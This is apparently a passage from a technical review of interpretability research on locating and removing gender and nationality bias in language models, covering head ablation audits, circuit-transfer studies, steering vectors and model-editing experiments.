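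DiffHeads computes its score using a vector r taken from the answer's first tokens, and a direct answer often begins with the name of the chosen group. A head could plausibly score highly on unfair answers just because it promotes that name.

In the abstract, Alam extends this problem to every fixed prompt, but the 0.95 comes from the terse answers alone. A longer refusal can mention both men and women, so longer answers might help separate naming a group from preferring it. Alam suggests other designs, such as comparing the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, comparing fair and unfair answers of similar length, or using the same prompt for both.

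### Removing the heads

Alam also used 80 new questions to test whether removing the selected heads makes the models fairer. The description of DiffHeads doesn't specify some choices, including how many heads to select and whether r comes from the last layer or from the layer of the head being scored. Alam tried both versions of r and removed ten heads each time. On Qwen, the two versions shared only two of their ten heads, so an unspecified choice changed most of the selected heads even though the prompts stayed the same.

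| Model and source of r | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, last layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, same layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, same layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, last layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 of 80 |

The rates leave out unclassifiable answers. Alam excluded the last row because more than a fifth of its answers were unclassifiable. None of the other three sets reduced unfairness, and one significantly increased it. A positive control produced a reliable effect on both models, so the experiment could detect effects of this kind. The audit also did not find that bias was concentrated in the late layers, where Han and colleagues had looked for it.

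Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than removing heads. In a separate test on Qwen, dropping the persona reduced the share of unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0%. With no persona, the original 60 questions produced only five unfair answers, too few to search for bias heads. Any heads the method finds therefore come from a model that the prompt has pushed into giving biased answers.

Removing random heads also had large and inconsistent effects. Alam removed ten random sets of heads from each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Excluding the sets that broke the model, the unfairness rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Removing the selected Qwen heads gave a rate of 0.775, which would seem much fairer if compared only with the random set at 1.000, but less fair if compared only with the set at 0.641. Han and colleagues' comparison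 with random heads is therefore hard to interpret unless it averages over many random sets.

### Broken text that counts as fair

Removing heads can also damage a model so badly that it no longer gives a clear answer. This can look like an improvement, depending on how researchers count the unclear answers. In an earlier test with 100 questions, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers and 2 fair ones. After Alam removed one random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that the labelling rule couldn't classify. If the 18 count as "not unfair", the unfairness rate falls from 98% to 80%. If they are left out, the rate is 80/82, or 97.6%, which is almost unchanged. Many of the answers contained errors such as "People from the the north".

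Leaving out the unclassifiable answers is not always enough. In the excluded test on Llama, the unfairness rate still fell by 0.127 when they were left out. Alam attributes this fall to the model breaking rather than to debiasing, but the evidence is weaker than for the Qwen example. An automatic check for repeated words and similar faults flagged only one of the 80 answers. In a sample that Alam labelled by hand, 8 of the 11 answers that the rule couldn't classify were clearly fair or unfair, so some of the 25 unclassifiable Llama answers may also have been ordinary.

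If all 25 answers were unfair, the rate would be 57 out of 80, or 0.71, about the same as before the heads were removed. If some were fair, the rate would be lower. By this count, the excluded test shows either no change or a reduction in unfairness. Excluding the test is reasonable, but the claim that no set of selected heads reduced unfairness depends on it. Someone would have to read the 25 answers to determine whether unfairness fell.

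*Attention Pruning* (2025), which describes another method for removing heads, also warns that "meaningless and random text has a low bias by default". In GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, removing random heads lowered the bias score from 0.399 to 0.168, the lowest of any method tried on that model. But the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 36 to 54 million. *Attention Pruning* guards against this by searching for heads whose removal keeps both bias and perplexity low. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested other ways of reducing bias and found that most of the debiased models had become worse at modelling language.

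### Sixty questions against 2,516

The audit is much smaller than the study it examines. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, whereas Han and colleagues collected 2,516. Both models ran in compressed 4-bit form, and Alam didn't test whether the compression changes which heads score highly. A set of rules, rather than a language model, judged the answers from their first 250 characters. These rules agreed with human labels on 86.7% of 120 answers, but Alam was the only annotator. At least a third of the step-by-step answers could not be classified.

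The failure to reduce unfairness could therefore come from the smaller scale or a difference in implementation, as Alam acknowledges. It is not enough to overturn the reductions that Han and colleagues report, but it is a good reason to replicate them independently with the original code.

Adding questions is less likely to fix the problem with the labels, because it comes from what counts as unfair. Han and colleagues' judge also treats choosing a group as unfair, and a model can hardly choose a group without naming it. In one of their examples, the judge labeled an answer unfair because it said that women are more likely to take on caregiving roles, even though the judge also described the explanation as nuanced. A head selected with such labels might respond to a stereotype, to the name of a group or to choosing between two options.

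### Does the problem extend to matched pairs?

Studies that use the prompt "The nurse said that" avoid the length problem, since the model only has to predict the next word. The same should hold for other methods that use matched pairs, such as the head ranking in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026). But Alam argues that matched pairs have a similar weakness. If the two prompts differ in only one word, any difference between them coincides perfectly with the presence of that word.

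Alam didn't test this argument on matched pairs, but the two-headed model illustrates it, since head G ranks first when "man" is the only replacement word. Activation patching can at least show that a head influences the choice between "he" and "she", which the DiffHeads score can't. Researchers would need to try other replacement words to learn which property of the word the head responds to.

Some studies combine matched prompts with labels based on the model's output, as Chandna and colleagues did with their positive and negative nationalities. The nationalities in one subset may also be more common in the training data or consist of fewer tokens, so a difference between the two subsets' edges could come from frequency or token count rather than sentiment. Comparing nationalities with the same number of tokens would at least rule out token count.

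## Do different components mean that the model uses different mechanisms?

Chandna and colleagues found that nationality and gender bias share few of their important edges, and concluded that the models use largely separate circuits for them. The student who compared names with stated gender reached a similar conclusion from two lists of attention heads. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that different components implement different mechanisms, meaning different ways of computing the answer. Researchers who study circuits disagree about this assumption, and several of them tested it in 2026 on tasks such as copying words, adding numbers and making verbs agree with their subjects. None of these studies is about social bias, so anything they imply about bias is an inference from other tasks.

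### Why the lists alone can't settle it

Suppose two models both predict "she" after "nurse", and a researcher searches each model twice for the components that cause this, once with the prompt "The nurse said that" and once with "The nurse cried because". In both models, the first search finds only head A and the second finds only head B, so the overlap between the two searches is zero.

In the first model, A and B do the same job. Each responds to the stereotype in any sentence, either one is enough for the model to predict "she", and the two searches happened to keep different ones. In the second model, A works only in sentences that end in "that", and B only in sentences that end in "because". The difference appears when the researcher runs each circuit on the other sentence:

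| | Interchangeable heads | Specialised heads |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two lists | 0 | 0 |
| Head A alone on the "because" sentence | predicts "she" | no preference |
| Head B alone on the "that" sentence | predicts "she" | no preference |

In a toy network like the first model, ACDC discarded one of two heads that were each sufficient on its own. Different mechanisms can also produce identical lists of components, because the same MLP layer may do different things on different prompts.

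### Circuits that fail on a new version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests of this kind on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four tasks. The first was completing the sentence about John and Mary with the right name, and the second was addition ("10 + 50 ="). In the third, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box (for example, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. In the fourth, sequence completion, the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They wrote 32 versions of these tasks. Versions of the same task differ in syntax, complexity (two people or three) or subject matter (names or single letters), but they require the model to do the same thing.

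They searched for a circuit on each version with Hanna and colleagues' refinement of edge attribution patching, known as EAP-IG. To see whether the circuit from version 1 works on version 2, they computed

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit 2 on version 2 − faithfulness of circuit 1 on version 2

and counted a failure if the shortfall exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. These are the numbers of pairs in which the circuits transferred:

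| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, and faithfulness sometimes fell sharply. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

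The total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Transfer in one direction is also weak evidence for different mechanisms. In one example from Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. We would expect this if the longer sum needs the same steps and some extra ones. The clearest evidence for different mechanisms is therefore the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version.

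Rai and colleagues also grouped the prompts automatically by which edges mattered for each, without using the version labels. For those seven pairs, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% by chance. In four of the seven, the circuits found on different groups also clearly worked on different versions. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

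*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a similar pattern for individual prompts. The researchers tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on verb agreement, the John and Mary task and the task with the dates of a war. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written with several templates. Their method, CEAP, follows an edge's value in small steps from one prompt of the pair to the other. It multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the products. EAP-IG instead treats the value as if it changed by the same amount in every step.

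The circuits clustered by template. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express a task in countless templates.

Circuits wouldn't group by template through chance alone, so the wording clearly influences which edges the method finds. But overlap between circuits can't show that these edges have different functions. The paper does include a functional test, in which a circuit from one prompt favoured the wrong answer on another, but it covers only one pair of prompts. The doubt about complete circuits is reasonable, but it goes further than this evidence supports.

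### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed much less about the prompts and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of random words. Each sequence contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. In the counterfactual, random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to match.

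Only the frequency of the words in the training data varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that mixed them. They drew three samples of words for each condition and searched with ACDC, which gave 75 circuits.

At first the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, those for rarer words contained more edges, and in all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. But on average the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own:

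| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered less, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a larger model has more routes for the same information, each search can select different ones, and few routes will appear in every circuit.

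One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They report that edges specific to one band improve accuracy on other bands nearly as much as on their own, by 73.3 percentage points compared with 75.6 in the largest model. But these gains are as large as the gap in accuracy between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit. Elsewhere they say that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The band-specific edges therefore probably include some that several conditions share, which would help on more than one band. The accuracies in the table don't depend on this argument.

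A test that never detects different mechanisms would also produce such a table. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of the trained models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The procedure used for the table found differences in both structure and function in these models. In a smaller experiment on verb agreement in the Pythia models, the circuits differed but transferred, as they had for copying.

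### Why both results may be right

Changing the frequency of random words alters a prompt less than making a sentence passive or adding a third person to it. A model could copy rare and common words in the same way and still process active and passive sentences differently. For gender bias, replacing one list of occupations with another is like changing word frequency, while moving from "The nurse said that" to a WinoBias sentence about a nurse and a farmer is like changing the sentence's structure. If this analogy holds, components should transfer between lists of occupations more often than between sentence forms.

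The two studies also use different standards for failure. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as transfer in one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits for rarer words contain most of the edges of the smaller ones. In their verb agreement experiment, circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words transferred better.

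Overlap doesn't predict any of these outcomes well. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped less than any of these medians, yet most of their performance transferred. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the models and search methods differ, but they don't support a general threshold below which two circuits count as different mechanisms.

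### How much two searches differ by chance

Low overlap means little until we know how much two searches overlap when the task stays the same. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on different samples from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, yet their circuits did equally well on each other's test prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from the same band was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample.

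Other searches are much more repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models distinguish people from things. Its prompt pairs change only the verb. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". As with gender bias, there is no single correct next word, so the paper compares the average logit of about 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

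Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. When they repeated the search with three different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. But how well the circuits transferred to related tasks involving people and things varied across datasets and models. A circuit can therefore be highly repeatable on one template and still depend on that template.

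An overlap of 0.4 with another dataset would be normal for the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, but far lower than chance variation would explain for the animacy circuits. Prama and colleagues found that overlap between "we" and "they" fell from the smallest model to the largest. In the copying study, overlap between repeated searches on the same band also fell as models grew, so some of the drop between "we" and "they" might come from the search itself. Repeating the search on new samples of "we" prompts would show how much.

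### When overlap is high

High overlap can be just as misleading. Li and Subramani (2026) found this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six unrelated or loosely related tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters and found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of its prompts.

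When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, EAP-IG circuits were very consistent across prompts, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But the circuit wasn't specific to the task, since zeroing out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing out another task's circuit. With RelP, another gradient-based method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, and removing those damages almost anything the model does.

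With single neurons as the units, the pattern reversed. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the task's circuit now covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit. Overlap therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the same mechanism. If it did, the low overlap here would mean that the model needs almost a separate mechanism for every addition problem, and the earlier high overlap would mean that it adds numbers and answers science questions in the same way.

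The search method affected which components were found more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP layers, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who searched for gender bias with one method and nationality bias with the other could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the biases.

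*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives another example, from models trained with most of their weights set to zero. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits overlapped more, both across templates of the same task and across different tasks. The greater overlap across templates therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had merged them into one mechanism. With fewer weights available, it may simply have used the same parts for several purposes.

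### Different edges, similar steering vectors

The comparisons so far changed the task's phrasing or its individual words. For bias, the problem is often the choice of counterfactual prompts, and *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed only these contrasting prompts. The aim was to make a model less toxic, or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user), by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes the model's output in a particular direction.

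The method first uses a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the residual stream into thousands of features. It links features in different layers if they are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. It then keeps the links that occur more often for target prompts, such as toxic ones, than for contrasting prompts, and averages the linked features in each layer to get the steering vector.

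Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B and tried new contrasting prompts. They compared the links and vectors with those from the original set. (The similarity of two vectors is their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.)

| Behaviour and contrasting prompts | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction in behaviour |
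|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity, new sample of the same kind | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity, general web text | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy, original set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy, new sample of the same kind | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, Wikipedia text | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
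| Sycophancy, general web text | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using general web text changed nearly all the edges found, but the vector still pointed in a fairly similar direction and made the output less toxic. We would expect this if different edges were partial descriptions of the same thing in the model.

The result is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it first appears. The links show which features are active together, and nobody tested them individually by patching. Averaging also makes the vector less sensitive to which features are included. Toxicity also seems easy to reduce, so two vectors that both reduce it needn't have much else in common. In a separate test, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained features with random ones, and the toxicity score still fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method.

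Sycophancy was much more sensitive to the contrast. Its target prompts are multiple-choice questions, so ordinary text differs from them in format as well as in sycophancy, and the resulting vectors had no useful effect. Even a new sample of matching questions lowered the reduction from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as the minimum for a meaningful effect. Another random division of the original examples worked as well as the first, so changing the sample doesn't always weaken the result.

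### What a transfer test can miss

Transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap is, but a circuit can transfer because it contains several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues created such circuits by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal numbers. In Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and one for entity binding had 0.12 on addition, so the tasks seemed to need different mechanisms. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, doing at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. About 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit.

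A bias dataset with 17 templates could unintentionally be a mixture of this kind. Circuits found on two such datasets might transfer perfectly because both contain the same two mechanisms. A similar objection applies to the majority circuit in the copying study, since it combines edges from several conditions.

The result also depends on what researchers leave intact outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. Most studies of gender bias select whole attention heads, which corresponds to keeping every outgoing edge. Even if a list of heads works on a second dataset, the heads may send information along different edges there.

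### Exchanging internal representations

Researchers can use an interchange test to compare the information that components carry in two conditions. They patch activations from prompts in the first condition into prompts from the second, then check whether the model uses them as it would use activations from the second condition.

If two circuits represent the same information in the same way, the inserted value should change the output as a value from the model's own condition does; otherwise, it should have the wrong effect or none. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that representations were interchangeable between frequency bands. This is more direct evidence than overlap for their view that the copying circuits share a mechanism, and it addresses the possibility that the circuits transfer only because they contain a mixture. Their conclusion is limited to connections between whole components.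 They did not test whether the model uses different features inside a component, or different positions in the text, for rare and common words.

The layer at which values are exchanged also matters. Close to the output, values that represent "predict *she*" may be interchangeable however the model arrived at them. If exchanges succeed only in the last layers, that would show that the two conditions share the final step. To compare how the model infers gender, researchers have to exchange values in earlier layers, before the pronoun is determined.

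### Names, stated gender and stereotypes

The student's comparison of names with stated gender doesn't settle whether the model uses different mechanisms. The overlap between the two lists of heads is weak evidence, because each search used only 20 prompts and we don't know how much a repeated search would differ. The ablations are better evidence. Ablating the heads found with name prompts had opposite effects on the two kinds of prompt, which is compatible with different mechanisms. But a fair transfer test needs both sets of heads to work on the prompts used to find them, and only the heads from the name prompts did.

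An interchange test could check whether prompts with names and prompts with stated genders share a representation of gender. Researchers could run GPT-2 on a sentence with "Alice" as the subject, store a value from a middle layer at the last word, and insert it into the run on a sentence with "Alex, who is male". They would then do the same with a value from "Alex, who is female". If both values raise the probability of "she" to about the same level, the two kinds of prompt share a representation of gender at that point, even if different heads put it there. If only the value from the stated-gender sentence raises it, that would support separate representations, provided that the value from the "Alice" sentence does raise it when inserted into the run on another sentence with a name.

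The model may use different mechanisms at some stages and the same mechanism at others. It has to learn from training that "Alice" is usually a woman's name, whereas "female" states the gender directly, so the first steps could differ. Later attention heads could still carry the result to the end of the sentence in the same way. The same may be true of "nurse" and "sister". Veloso and Schütze tested each of their two gender circuits on the other circuit's prompts. This is the closest that work on gender bias has come to the transfer tests described here, but its success is hard to interpret because the counterfactuals are gendered.

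Chandna and colleagues rely only on overlap to separate nationality bias from gender bias and to conclude that the model uses different edges for two wordings of the nationality prompt. A useful first step would be a transfer test between the two wordings, to see how well a circuit still works after a small change in wording before comparing one bias with another.

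## Does a localisation made on one dataset help to reduce bias on another?

Researchers who locate the components behind a bias usually hope to repair them, and the repair can also test the localisation. If the attention heads found with "The nurse said that" cause gender bias in general, changing them should reduce bias in other kinds of sentences too. Chintam and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small and found that changing the heads reduced bias on one new dataset but not clearly on another, though both results are weaker evidence about the localisation than they seem.

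### Training ten heads on balanced text

Chintam and colleagues continued training GPT-2 small on BUG, a set of almost 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each version of the experiment, they updated only one part of the model. They then measured how often the model gave the more stereotypical option a higher probability. For the original model, this share was 0.58 on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, 0.63 on WinoBias and 0.84 on Professions.

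The table shows the relative improvement, averaged over five training runs. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the original model (p < 0.05).

| Part of the model trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from the learned mask | 4.8%* | 0.9% | 2.9%* | 17.5% |
| Ten heads with the largest indirect effects | 3.5%* | 1.4% | 1.9%* | 16.6% |
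| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| All attention layers | −0.6% | 0.1% | 0.6%* | 19.1% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2%* | 3.2%* | 12.6% |
| Full model | −1.4% | 4.6%* | 2.3% | 44.2% |

(The heads from the ACDC circuit have exactly the same results as those with the largest indirect effects, on all seven measures in the paper. The two sets differ by at least one head, so one row may be a copying error.)

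Training the heads from the learned mask lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 0.58 to 0.55, more than a third of the way to the ideal of 0.5. Training ten random heads on the same text had almost no effect. These results are the best evidence that the localisation is useful beyond Professions, since CrowS-Pairs has sentences with a different structure and covers more than occupations.

The random heads are an imperfect baseline because they could come from any layer, while most of the located heads are in the last four. But training all of the last four attention layers didn't improve the CrowS-Pairs score either, so the located heads' late position alone doesn't explain the result. Training ten random heads from those four layers would show whether it matters which late heads are trained or only that few of them are.

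On WinoBias, the located heads did slightly worse than the random ones, and neither result was significant. Chintam and colleagues write that the last four attention layers achieved the best reduction, but their table shows a slightly larger one for the full model (4.6% against 4.2%). Both scores round to 0.60, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Training a large part of the model worked better on WinoBias than training the heads the search selected.

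Perplexity rose by about the same amount for located and random heads, so the rise probably comes from training on BUG and not from the choice of heads. Chintam and colleagues conclude that narrow interventions do less damage than broad ones. This is true compared with the full model, but perplexity rose least for the last four attention layers. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, scores fell by 2.4% for the heads from the learned mask, 3.4% for the last four layers and 3.9% for the full model.

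### Implicit or explicit bias

Chintam and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to the difference between implicit and explicit gender bias. They don't say which dataset tests which form, and their explanation doesn't fit the results very well. Professions and WinoBias both link occupations to pronouns, so we might expect heads found on Professions to help more on WinoBias than on CrowS-Pairs, but they helped more on CrowS-Pairs.

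The training text, BUG, may be part of the reason. It was collected to study gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to, and WinoBias tests for the same bias. A model with many trainable parameters could learn from BUG how to treat such sentences, wherever its original bias came from. But neither explanation accounts for why training all attention layers, which include the last four, improved WinoBias by only 0.1%.

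Measures of bias can also disagree when debiasing doesn't target particular components. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) debiased GPT-2 small using text with gendered words swapped, such as "her" and "his". The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 56.9% to 55.0%. The paper also used SEAT, which measures how closely a model associates sentences about women and men with topics such as family, career, science and the arts. None of the six SEAT tests showed a significant association before debiasing, but three did afterwards, and on one of them the effect size rose from −0.02 to 0.86. A method can therefore seem to work on one dataset and fail on another without having changed the wrong components.

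Jeoung and Diesner also repeated the search for attention heads after debiasing. The top heads were in layer 0 of the original model but in layers 1 and 5 of the debiased one. They compared only the top three heads, so the result is rough, but it suggests that a localisation can go out of date once researchers change the model.

### Overwriting the most important edges

Chandna and colleagues tried to reduce bias without any training. While the model read a prompt, they patched its top-ranked edges with values from the counterfactual prompt. They did this for 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. The bias changed as follows:

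| Prompt | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | +8.9% | −9.2% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4% | −71.3% | −35.4% |
| "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −21.9% | −2.9% | −28.8% |
| "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" | −19.9% | −1.2% | −25.0% |

The bias fell in 11 of 12 cases, but by widely varying amounts. In GPT-2 Large, the method removed most of the measured bias with one nationality template and increased it with the other, although the two templates mean nearly the same thing.

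Chandna and colleagues seem to have tested the edges found with each template only on that template, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reduce bias on another. The method also makes a reduction in bias likely, because replacing the values on every edge would make the model produce exactly its output for the counterfactual prompt, such as the neutral-looking "Emirati people are so". Replacing some of the values may therefore reduce the bias by partly removing the information that the sentence is about Afghans. A comparison with the same number of random edges would show how much the ranking contributes to the reduction.

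Overwriting the edges also affected other abilities. Chandna and colleagues tested the models on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and on CoNLL-2003, where it is to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. In GPT-2 Small, overwriting the nationality edges lowered performance by 18% to 23% on grammar and by 13% to 20% on names, while overwriting the gender edges lowered it by less than 3% on either task. In Llama-2, the gender edges had the larger effect, lowering performance by 3.9% to 7.1%, while the nationality edges lowered it by at most 2.1%. In the one case where bias rose, GPT-2 Large's performance also fell by 3.1% on grammar and 6.0% on names.

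Chandna and colleagues conclude that the edges for bias also serve other language tasks. This is plausible, since the top-ranked edge in GPT-2 Large contributes much to the model's predictions on any topic. But overwriting hundreds of random edges might also lower performance, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the edges for bias.

### Removing stereotypes but keeping names

Shan and Mueller (2025) ran a more direct test across tasks in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes about professions but still recognise that "Ming" is probably an Asian name. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and told it to label each with a gender or a race. In other prompts, they told it to label professions with a level of education.

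They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the 100 most important features in each layer, using two methods. Attribution estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of the model's answer, and correlation measured how closely each feature's activity followed a demographic label. They set the selected features to zero.

They measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

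bias = sum over all labels of P(label) × log(P(label) / R(label))

Here P is the share of answers with a given label. For race and gender, R gives every label an equal share, so a model that calls every engineer male gets a high score. For education, R comes from US employment statistics.

Removing some features found on one task reduced bias on another. When Shan and Mueller removed the features that attribution had found for the gender of names, gender bias about professions fell by 6.1% and name recognition improved by 0.8%. Removing the features for the race of names reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2% and name recognition by 2.1%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and name recognition use independent mechanisms.

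This is a broader success than most studies of localisation report, but the conclusion is too strong. Attribution selected these features because they seemed to matter for labelling names, yet removing them hardly changed the model's accuracy on that task. Other features may have compensated, or the probability of the right label may have fallen but stayed the highest. Shan and Mueller also describe racial bias as "deeply entangled" with the recognition of demographic groups, which is hard to reconcile with independence. Removing one set of features, chosen by correlation on the race of professions, lowered name recognition by 14.5% and barely reduced bias.

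The effects differed between professions too. Removing the features for the race of names made answers about engineers and sheriffs much more balanced, but answers about janitors and carpenters less balanced. An average over all the professions hides these increases in bias.

For education, the method of selecting features determined whether bias rose or fell:

| Features selected by | Education bias | Gender bias | Racial bias |
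|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |
| Correlation | −30.7% | −4% | +3% |

Without the features selected by attribution, the model gave "Bachelor's" as the level of education for almost everything, including all its answers about teachers. A study that measured only gender and race would have missed this problem and reported a success.

Veloso and Schütze got a less encouraging result when they removed neurons found with stereotyped prompts, because the models also became worse at recognising that a sister is female. The two studies used different models, components and tests of gender knowledge, so they don't directly contradict each other. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* reports a better result in LLaMA models, where editing the weights of the components that mediate gender bias reduced the bias on three tasks without harming performance on unrelated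 ones. To judge whether this supports the localisation, we need to know what the same edit would have achieved elsewhere in the model.

### Changing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

The best-known test of this question concerns facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. To locate a fact such as the city of the Space Needle, they added noise to the subject, which made the model forget the answer. They then restored the original values in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

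tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noise)) / (p(original) − p(noise))

This is causal tracing, a form of activation patching with noise. Next, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer. They measured success as

rewrite score = (p(false answer after edit) − p(false answer before edit)) / (1 − p(false answer before edit))

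The tracing effect at the edited layer was a poor predictor of the rewrite score, which should be higher for facts with a large effect if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

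ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, which may partly explain the low correlations. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

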